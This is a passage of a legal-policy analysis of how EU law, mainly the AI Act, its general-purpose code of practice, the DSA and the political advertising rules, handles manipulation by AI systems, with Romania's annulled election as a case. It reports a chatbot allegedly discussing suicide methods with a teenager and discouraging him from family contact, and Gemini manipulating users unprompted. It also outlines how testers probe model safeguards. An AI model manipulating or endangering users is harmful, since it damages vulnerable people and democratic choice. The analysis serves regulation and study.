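In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the proposed ban's focus on individual harm. They argued that harm can build up from events that are each too minor to count, and that the draft neglected harm to groups. They also objected to excluding harm caused by factors outside the system, because a system's harm often comes from how its users interact with one another.

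Lawmakers partly addressed this by mentioning groups in the final text and referring in a recital to harms that accumulate over time. An authority can therefore add up the harm a companion app has done to one person over a year. It is still doubtful whether the authority can do the same when a chatbot has done slight harm to each of a million people in a day.

Joshua Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the ban is unlikely to prevent the harm that can build up over months of conversation with a chatbot that keeps reinforcing a user's low mood. The Act recognises such harm in principle, but it is hard to prove, because no single message need be harmful and the user's life changes in other ways over the same period.

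The usual reply to these critics is that the ban is preventive, so an authority can act on likely harm without waiting for a victim or reconstructing what anyone was thinking. This answers Krook's problem well, because an authority could rely on tests showing that a companion app tends to leave vulnerable users worse off. It doesn't answer Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's point about groups, since a harm that is trivial for each person remains trivial however likely it is. The critics are right on that point, at least while authorities follow the Commission's reading.

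### One death

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from talking to his family. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that it was to blame, saying that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use.

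This case is the reverse of the voting example, because nobody disputes that a death is significant harm and the argument is about its cause. A court deciding on damages has to consider this boy and his earlier history, and a general statistic about ChatGPT's users would not settle what caused his death. His conversations with the chatbot are far better evidence than anything available about Marta, because they record what he wrote and how it answered.

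Article 5 does not apply to a death in California, but a European authority with a similar case would instead ask whether the chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique that was reasonably likely to cause such deaths among its users, and whether the company had taken proper precautions. The European Commission considers that a system which encourages self-harm reaches the threshold of significant harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, but it does mean that the risk was foreseeable from then on.

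The use of a manipulative technique might be the hardest part to prove. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a desperate user is dangerous, but it isn't obviously manipulating him, and the exemption for incidental manipulation might apply. So a company could be liable for a death under ordinary product law without breaking the manipulation ban.

A fine under Article 5 would not compensate the family either. To be compensated, Europeans have to rely on liability law, which the AI Act leaves in place. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software and medically recognised psychological harm, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts presume a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive does not cover someone like Marta,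 whose only complaint is that she was talked into a vote.

### Laws with different conditions

Legislators could have written the ban without requiring significant harm, and other laws on manipulation do without it.

| Rule | Does anyone have to prove harm? | Does anyone have to prove intent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Yes, significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely | No |
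| EU consumer law | No, a likely effect on a customer's decision is enough | No |
| Texas AI law | No | Yes |
| AI Act, nudification ban | No | From users, but not from providers with poor safeguards |

**Consumer law.** The European Commission points out that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which inspired the AI Act's idea of distortion, has no threshold of significant harm. This makes Ana's case much easier, because a consumer authority would only have to show that the chatbot misled people about the cost of the loan and that an average borrower was likely to choose differently as a result. The size of each customer's loss, whether €1,000 or €10, would not be decisive. The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. An authority doesn't have to consider the average consumer when it challenges one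 of these.

Consumer law can set a low threshold because it covers only what businesses do to their customers. It doesn't apply to a party seeking votes or a foreign government spreading rumours. The AI Act's ban protects everyone in every setting. Without a harm threshold, it might apply to a charity's sentimental appeal or a campaign leaflet that exaggerates, and courts would have to protect free speech by some other means.

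The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt, but it does have to prove the company's intent, and a company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking doesn't intend their deaths. The facts alleged in *Raine* would probably not meet this test. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, companies get 60 days to correct a violation, and the penalty for one that they can't correct is at most $200,000.

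The Texas and European rules have different weaknesses. The Texas law requires intent, so it would miss the bank whose chatbot learned by itself to frighten borrowers, because the bank meant no harm, even if customers lost their homes. Someone who builds a chatbot to incite violence would violate the Texas law immediately, while a European authority would need to show that significant harm was likely, which would be easy in that example.

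The AI Act's nudification ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban to the Act, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that it has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban doesn't mention harm or anyone's behaviour, but the recitals describe such images of adults as a form of sexual violence that can do lasting psychological damage. Because lawmakers settled the question of harm for every case, victims don't have to prove how much they suffered.

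The nudification ban still has conditions. A provider breaks it by supplying a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and makes them as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without much technical modification. A user breaks it only by making such images on purpose. An inspector can test most of this by entering a photograph and checking the output, whereas testing for manipulation would require thousands of volunteers and a control group.

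Lawmakers could not copy this approach for manipulation as a whole, because a manipulative sentence isn't recognisable the way a nude image is. "You'll regret it if you wait" is a threat from a loan chatbot and good advice from a doctor. They could copy it for a few practices that are nearly always wrong, such as imitating a relative's voice to ask for money. Consumer law already combines a list like that with a general rule, and doing the same here would spare authorities the hardest questions in the clearest cases. It wouldn't help with the political chatbot, whose individual sentences look like ordinary campaigning.

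### Who enforces the ban

Each EU country has to appoint market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with the law. They can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, which Ana or anyone else with grounds to suspect a violation can make. If a case crosses borders, the national authority has to inform the European Commission and the other countries, and the Commission can decide whether the system is prohibited. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the rules for the EU's own institutions.

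The Digital Omnibus left the wording of the manipulation ban alone but changed who applies it to the largest companies. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. It makes the AI Office, a part of the Commission, the only enforcer for two groups of AI systems, with some exceptions:

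- systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as the chatbot Grok on the social network X.

Other companies and organisations that use these systems still answer to national authorities. If a political party runs its campaign chatbot on ChatGPT, the AI Office would oversee OpenAI and a national authority would oversee the party. The two would have to share evidence about the same conversations. A national authority can ask the AI Office to take up a case, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

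The best evidence of how a chatbot affects people is usually on the provider's servers, so the AI Office's power to obtain it matters for proving cause and effect. The Office can demand information, inspect business premises in the EU, and order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how it works. Under rules adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a company may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The Office can also close a case by making a company's promises legally binding, and it has to publish its decisions.

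Fines for violating Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €1 million would therefore pay at most €70,000, which may not deter someone running a profitable scam.

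National authorities may be unable to enforce the manipulation ban. EU countries were supposed to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the nudification ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law. This gap would also affect the manipulation ban, which relies on the same authorities.

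The EU-level team is small too. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

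No published decision or judgment appears to have applied the manipulation ban in the nearly two years since it took effect. This is partly because of missing authorities. Another reason is probably that an authority that suspects a company of manipulating its customers can use consumer or data protection law instead, without having to prove significant harm. Until a case reaches the Court of Justice, nobody can be sure whether a small harm to each of a million people counts as significant.

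## Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk of general-purpose models

The AI Act has a second set of rules relevant to manipulation, which apply even if nobody has been harmed. A company that builds one of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess whether people could use the model to manipulate others on a large scale, and reduce that risk if it is too high. The company has this duty even if each person would lose very little.

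### Which risks and models count

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build products on the model.

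Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, negative effects on democratic processes, discrimination and the spread of false content. It mentions disinformation that threatens democratic values, though not manipulation by name. The political party's chatbot probably falls outside Article 5 because a changed vote isn't an injury. It fits the definition of systemic risk much better, since that definition covers effects on society as a whole even if nobody can name a victim.

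Manipulation is less obviously specific to the most advanced models. In the British experiments, extra training made a small downloadable model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A company could therefore argue that its new model adds little to an existing risk. The best reply is that advanced models may be able to do things small ones can't, such as planning a campaign and running hundreds of convincing personas for months. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it yet.

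Article 51 presumes that a model falls under these rules if it exceeds the computing threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, based partly on its number of users, so it could designate a fairly modest model that runs a very popular assistant. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, many of them no longer advanced, and asked the Commission to update it.

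Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have four extra duties under Article 55. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattacks.

### What the code means by harmful manipulation

The European Commission's code of practice lists the risks that providers have to assess under Article 55, which doesn't list them itself. The code defines one of these risks, harmful manipulation, as "risks from enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The definition also covers the targets, methods and possible effects.

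The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a single person can be enough. The definition would cover a foreign government using a model to run six fake economists who befriend a finance minister online and gradually talk her out of a bank rescue. The code doesn't specify how large a population has to be or whose decisions are high-stakes.

The methods are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations and where people are unaware of the influence or can't reasonably detect it. "Particularly" implies that open influence can count too. Persuasion can be honest, so only the word "distortion" separates propaganda from a good public health campaign, and the code doesn't define it. The code doesn't define "strategic" either. The word suggests a plan, which might exclude a popular assistant that leans towards one party by accident.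 But the code elsewhere lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of systemic risk, which counts against that reading.

The effects requirement is met if the model's capabilities could undermine democratic processes or fundamental rights. A distorted belief counts even if it never leads to a decision. This covers an assistant that slowly changes what someone values, a case that was hard to fit into Article 5.

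| | Manipulation ban (Article 5) | Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI system and how someone supplies or uses it | A general-purpose model and what it makes possible |
| Trigger | A manipulative or deceptive technique that materially distorts behaviour | The model's classification as one with systemic risk |
| Harm | Significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely | Possible large-scale effects, including on democracy |
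| Who acts | Providers and deployers must avoid the practice; national authorities or the AI Office enforce the ban | The model's provider assesses and reduces the risk; the AI Office supervises |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

A company can break Article 55 by failing to check its model for manipulation risks, even if nobody has used the model to manipulate anyone. Complying with the article doesn't guarantee that nobody will use the model to manipulate an election.

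### How the definition changed

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with over 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission. All three drafts and the final code listed manipulation as a risk, but the definition changed each time.

| Version | Name of the risk | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale persuasion, manipulation, disinformation or misinformation; examples include loss of trust in the media |
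| Second draft | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference |
| Third draft | Harmful manipulation | Distortion of behaviour that changes a decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale |
| Final code | Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

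The first draft described the risk so broadly that it could have covered almost any successful mass communication. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) narrowed the risk to harmful manipulation and clarified that a capability such as persuasion isn't a risk in itself.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, took its main conditions from Article 5, so most of the same problems of proof would have applied. But an accompanying guide made the risk easier to establish, since it treated the risk as present unless a provider could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that a system built on its model might use manipulative or deceptive techniques. Hardly any provider could do that, given that Gemini used such techniques in 8.8% of its replies without being told to. The final code contains neither the guide nor the requirement of significant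 harm. It also omits the third draft's example of large-scale fraud, although a big enough fraud could still fit the definition.

Other risks were removed from the list. The first two drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". The digital rights group CDT, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), objected that recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act were alarmed that assessing various risks to rights and democracy had become voluntary. The drafters had already explained in the third draft that other parts of the Act or other laws dealt better with some of the omitted risks. This is reasonable, but manipulation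 stayed on the list even though other laws deal with it too.

### Taking one model through the process

Suppose a company that has signed the code is about to release a new model, and the political party wants to build its chatbot on that model. For most risks, the company would first decide whether they were systemic. It can skip that step for manipulation, which is on the list of risks that every signatory has to assess.

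The company starts by writing scenarios. In one, a political party uses the model to talk to two million voters. In another, a foreign agency uses it to pose as friends of government officials, and in a third, the company's own assistant favours one side. Under the code, the company largely decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

The company must then run evaluations that are at least state of the art. These can include studies of what people achieve with the model's help, simulations, and attempts by testers to get around its safeguards. The testers have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, so testing only the public version isn't enough. For manipulation, they should presumably try the methods that worked in the British experiments, such as telling the model to use many facts, or generating a dozen replies and sending the most persuasive.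 They should also have access to a version with the fewest safeguards.

The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is enough to measure how far a conversation changes people's minds, but not whether the change lasts, which Hackenburg and colleagues took between five and ten months to establish. The company must normally also bring in independent evaluators. It doesn't need them if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is no more capable or risky than one already accepted as safe.

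The company uses all this to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". The company then compares the model with its own risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the company must estimate when a future model will reach it. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests have underestimated the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't release the model until it has reduced the risk.

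Safeguards depend on how the company releases the model. If customers use it through the company's servers, the company can watch for covert campaigns, close accounts and limit some features to vetted customers. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, though refusing all persuasion would stop it from helping a smoker quit. The company can't monitor people who download the model and run it themselves, and they may be able to train the refusals away. The code requires safeguards that withstand such attempts, so in principle a company might have to keep a very manipulative model on its own servers.

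By the time it releases a model, the company sends the AI Office a report with its test results, its reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The company publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so voters may never learn how much persuasion it considered acceptable.

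After release, the company has to monitor the model's use and report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It is 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Elections are not listed. If the party's chatbot misled thousands of voters, the company might have to report it as a breach of fundamental rights law, but it would first have to identify a law that the party had broken. It would also have to know about the campaign, which it would not if the campaign had stayed secret.

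### Why there is no agreed threshold

The code requires a measurable limit but doesn't say what to measure or how high the limit should be. A provider would probably measure how far the model changes beliefs and behaviour and how often it uses manipulative techniques, as Google DeepMind's researchers did. It could also measure how long the changes last and whether people notice the influence.

None of these measures is a good limit by itself. The experiments showed that a model can change many minds with few manipulative techniques, and that it can get people to act without changing their opinions.

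Comparison with humans doesn't provide a natural limit either. By May 2026, AI models had already beaten elite debaters in text conversations. A company whose top tier was "more persuasive than an expert" would therefore have to add a higher one, because the code requires a tier that the model hasn't reached. Nobody knows what would happen to a society at that higher level. Setting a limit for biological weapons is hard too, but there is at least a recognisable event to prevent, such as a novice making a dangerous virus.

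The largest difficulty is that societal harm depends on reach as well as persuasiveness. A model that moves people by 8 points across 100 million political conversations could do more harm than one that moves them by 16 points across a million.

*16 points × 1 million = 16 million*

*8 points × 100 million = 800 million*

The second model is half as persuasive but produces fifty times as much change in total, yet a limit of 10 points would block only the first. The code allows companies to include risk estimates in their tiers and lists the number of users as a source of risk, so a company could set a limit that combines persuasiveness with the number of users. It would then have to predict, before releasing the model, how many people would use it and for what.

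The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* describes a €9.08 million tender through which the Commission sought technical assistance with this. One of its six lots covers harmful manipulation. In the tender notice, the Commission asked contractors to produce risk scenarios with "corresponding thresholds" and to build evaluation tools that only the Commission would have. The tender does not appear to have produced a public threshold for manipulation so far. Meanwhile, each company sets its own, and these thresholds differ a good deal.

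### Too vague or too broad

In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy criticises the final code for describing the risks to democracy too vaguely. The group wants a separate category for civic discourse and elections, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act. This category would include specific threats such as fake calls that discourage people from voting, forged election records and microtargeted political advertising. The group also complains that only 11% of drafting participants came from civil society, while nearly half came from industry.

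The group somewhat overstates how little the code contains when it says that risks to democracy appear only in the definition of harmful manipulation. The code also names democratic processes and false content among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for other systemic risks. Each signatory still decides whether those risks are systemic, though, and the group's main criticism is sound, because it is much harder to test whether a model "could undermine democratic processes" than whether it will write a thousand messages telling people that polling day has moved.

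Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, thought the list was too broad. Its paper on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), argues that there was no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on platforms. It adds that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, even though their commercial interests might conflict with public health. It also says that large companies could produce some sort of test results, but small developers who relied on established science would have no way to show that they had been careful. Hugging Face suggested making the manipulation assessment optional, at least until the code's next review.

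Its point about evidence was fair for social media posts, where influence operations have mostly struggled to find an audience. It is weaker for conversations, where the largest experiments came out later. The complaint about definitions was a little unfair to the third draft, which relied on the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, but it applies well to the final code, which doesn't rely on those guidelines. The two critics nearly agree on this. A short list of standard scenarios and tests would give the European Partnership for Democracy much of the detail it wants, and small developers would know what they have to do.

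### Who signed and what the Commission can do

The code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on manipulation. Meta, whose downloadable Llama models the British researchers trained to be more persuasive, had not signed.

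A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55. It has to show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risk, and it loses the convenience of having the Commission check it against a known list. But it could argue that manipulation isn't specific to the most advanced models and so isn't a systemic risk, an argument that signatories have in effect agreed not to make.

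The AI Office promised not to penalise signatories during the first year if they were still implementing their commitments in good faith. That promise expired on 2 August 2026, when the rules on models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently.

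The AI Office also meets signatories in a taskforce. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the taskforce discussed clauses that let a company change its safety approach if competitors release capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office insisted that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. These limits matter for manipulation because a company can nearly always point to a persuasive model that is already available.

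As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or any other formal measure against a model because of manipulation. It may have asked companies for information privately. Four months is also a short time for a unit that had 36 staff in July, though the experts who led the drafting had recommended 100. The easiest case would probably be against a company that tested carelessly or not at all. Proving that a company tested properly but then released a model that was too persuasive would be much harder, because the Commission would have to decide how persuasive a model may be.

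## Rules on disinformation, platforms and political advertising

A chatbot that misleads voters may escape the manipulation ban because nobody can show significant harm, and the rules on models don't specify how persuasive a model may be. Other EU rules mostly avoid both problems. They regulate the platforms that carry political messages and how those messages are funded and labelled, and an authority can usually enforce them without showing that anyone changed their mind. Several of them target disinformation, which only partly overlaps with manipulation.

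### True manipulation and sincere falsehoods

The EU usually defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people or to gain money or political advantage, and that may harm the public. Misinformation is a falsehood that people share without meaning harm. Manipulation depends on how an influence affects people's reasoning, so true content can manipulate too.

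Suppose a foreign agency runs a thousand fake local accounts before an election.

| Post | True? | Manipulation? | Disinformation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts share genuine burglary reports all day, so that residents think crime is soaring | Yes | Yes | Arguably, because the overall impression is misleading |
| The accounts share an invented report that a candidate took a bribe | No | Yes | Yes |
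| A retired teacher believes the bribery report and warns her friends | No | No | No, it is misinformation |
| A party publishes an accurate comparison of tax plans | Yes | No | No |

A fact-checker could expose the invented bribe but would find no error in the burglary reports, even though those may mislead more people. The teacher repeats a falsehood, but she is trying to inform her friends, and few people would want the state to punish her.

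None of the rules below bans disinformation outright. They rely mainly on things an inspector can check without deciding whether a post is true, such as whether an account is fake or who paid for the post.

### What platforms have to do

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A social network might break it by hiding the button that turns off personalised recommendations, or by asking again every day after a user has said no. Article 25 resembles the AI Act's manipulation ban in wording, but does not require significant harm.

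Article 25 covers only a platform's own interface, so fake accounts don't breach it, whatever they post. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. They must consider whether people are exploiting the service with bots or fake accounts. If so, they might remove the accounts or change what their algorithms recommend. They don't have to delete lawful posts just for being false. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

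The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began as a voluntary code in 2018 and has been part of the DSA's framework since July 2025. Platforms, advertising companies and fact-checkers choose which commitments to sign, such as cutting off advertising income for disinformation or acting against fake accounts and malicious deepfakes. Signatories that run AI systems promise to take account of the practices that the AI Act prohibits, including manipulation.

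Platforms can legally refuse to sign, and X left the earlier version in 2023. But when the Commission judges whether a very large platform has met its duties under the DSA, it can count an unexplained refusal against the platform.

### Who pays for political messages

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers messages that are paid for or part of an advertising campaign, if they come from political actors or are designed and likely to influence a vote. Personal opinions are exempt. Each advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor, and readers must be able to find out how much the sponsor paid and which election the advertisement concerns.

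Advertisers may use personal data to target people with political adverts online only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. They may not build profiles from sensitive information such as religion or political opinions. In the last three months before a vote, companies may not sell political advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU, with few exceptions.

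An advertisement can break these rules even if it is accurate and persuades nobody. This makes them far easier to apply than Article 5 of the AI Act, especially to personalised persuasion. If a party used data on voters' religion to frighten each voter differently, an authority could object to the use of the data without having to assess how the advertisements affected voters.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. This closed a channel that honest campaigns had used openly, but it affected covert campaigns less because they never label their messages.

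### Labels and high-risk systems

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect, though the Digital Omnibus gave them longer to do this for systems already on the market. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

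Labels address only the undisclosed use of AI, so the political party's chatbot can comply fully with Article 50 even if 30% of its claims are wrong. Rewriting a short post can also remove the marks that identify its text as AI-generated.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or ..." or how people vote. This clearly covers a party's chatbot for winning votes, but not tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans canvassers' routes. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, allow for human oversight, keep records and register the system in an EU database. The Act therefore allows AI to be used to win votes, unless it manipulates people in a way that meets all the conditions for the ban in Article 5.

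The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, before they apply.

The word "intended" also limits what Annex III covers, because it refers to the provider's purpose. An ordinary assistant that happens to lean towards one candidate is therefore not high-risk, even though by the earlier calculation it could change more votes than a covert chatbot. But a political party that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a campaign tool can't avoid the duties this way, because the Act treats the party as the provider of a high-risk system.

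### One campaign and four actors

A hypothetical foreign government wants a candidate to win an election in an EU country. Two months before the vote, it hires a consultancy outside the EU, which uses a commercial AI model to run 5,000 personas on a large video platform. The personas pose as local voters, argue in the comments and make friends. The consultancy also hires a local advertising agency, which pays influencers to praise the candidate without revealing who is behind the campaign.

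| Actor | Main rules | What an authority has to show | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | AI Act, Articles 5 and 55 | It failed to assess or reduce the risk of manipulation, or left out feasible safeguards | A careful company can still miss the campaign |
| Operator (the consultancy) | AI Act, Articles 5 and 50, and Annex III from December 2027; political advertising regulation | For Article 50, that it hid the AI; for Article 5, changed decisions and significant harm | It is abroad, and may be impossible to identify or fine |
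| Platform | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Its measures against such campaigns were inadequate | Smaller platforms and private messages |
| Advertiser (the agency) | Political advertising regulation | Someone paid for messages designed to influence the vote, and the sponsor was hidden or foreign | Disguised payments, and supporters who repeat the message for free |

The model provider sees only requests, and most of them look harmless, such as one for a friendly reply to a comment about petrol prices. The provider may notice that one customer is writing as thousands of people. If it closes the account, the consultancy can switch to a downloadable model that nobody monitors. A provider that has tested its model and watches for misuse has probably met its duties, even if the campaign succeeds.

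The consultancy most clearly breaks Article 50, because it built a system that talks to people and designed it to pass as human. Its technique is also plainly deceptive under Article 5, but, as in other cases, the authority would find it hard to treat a changed vote as significant harm. Article 5 has no separate ban on AI-generated personas in political messaging. The AI Act applies to the consultancy because people in the EU see its output, but it would be hard to collect a fine from a company protected by a friendly government.

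The platform can see the accounts but not the prompts that produced their posts. It can remove the accounts for being fake without judging what they posted. To penalise the platform, the Commission would have to show that the platform's precautions were inadequate, which it could do even if the campaign changed no votes. A platform that made a serious effort but was still deceived would have a good defence.

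The case against the agency is the simplest because the agency is in the EU and has bank records. With two months to go before the vote, it is banned from working for any foreign sponsor. But it might say it didn't know where the money came from, and some influencers might not realise they were part of a political campaign.

No company sees the whole operation. The disinformation code encourages platforms to share information about influence operations that move between services, but signing it is voluntary. The agency's payments would also not appear in any platform's data.

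The EU's election rules are much stronger against concealment than against open manipulation. The personas break them by hiding the AI and the money, and it makes little difference whether what they say is true. A domestic party that runs a labelled chatbot with its own funds hides nothing, so the rules barely restrict it, even if the chatbot is more persuasive and less accurate than the personas.

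### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the closest real case. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what followed. Romania's defence council reported cyberattacks and accused TikTok of giving one candidate preferential treatment. On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the result after a recount. Two days later the president declassified intelligence files on the campaign, and on 6 December the same court unanimously annulled the entire election. Nearly 48,000 Romanians had already voted in the second round, according to *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*.

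According to allegations in the files, 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu became highly active two weeks before the first round. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been mostly dormant. Someone apparently coordinated the accounts through a channel on the messaging app Telegram. The cyberattacks seem to have achieved little. Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate* reports that, according to Romania's intelligence service, the attackers got into only a mapping server linked to the electoral register.

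The judges' reasons overlapped with concerns in the EU's advertising rules. Videos promoting Georgescu lacked the labels that Romanian election law required. He had declared no campaign spending, which the files contradicted. The judges also objected that social media algorithms had promoted him aggressively, and that the campaign had used digital technologies and artificial intelligence without being open about it.

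There is little evidence about what part AI played in Romania's annulled election. Neither the Strasbourg court's account of the ruling nor Dobrescu's (2025) summary, *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, identifies an AI system or describes what one did. Coordinated accounts and unlabelled videos don't require generative AI. *The unfinished story of Romania's annulled election*, in Green European Journal, describes a September 2025 report by Romanian prosecutors on a network linked to Russia. The prosecutors alleged that the network combined AI-generated content with fake social media pages, advertising and copies of trusted news sites, and that it used more than 2,000 Facebook pages to find receptive audiences, anger them about the government, and then turn them towards Georgescu as the vote approached. AI was one of several tools, and it is unclear how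 much it contributed. The case is much better evidence about coordinated accounts and hidden funding than about AI persuasion.

Romania's general prosecutor blamed Russia for influencing the cancelled 2024 presidential election, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, has said that Georgescu benefited "without a doubt" from infrastructure created by Russia. He has also said that intelligence services can recognise signs of Russian interference but find it much harder to prove, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian president promises report on 2024 cancelled elections*.

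In November 2026, Dan said that the annulment was not legally based on Russian interference, then clarified within hours that Russia had still tried to manipulate the election. His office attributes the annulment to opaque promotion on social media, unmarked advertising and breaches of campaign finance rules, according to Elbers's *2024* (2026). Dan had promised a detailed public report, but there was still none two years after the annulment (Digi24, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*, 2026), and he has suggested that there may never be a separate report.

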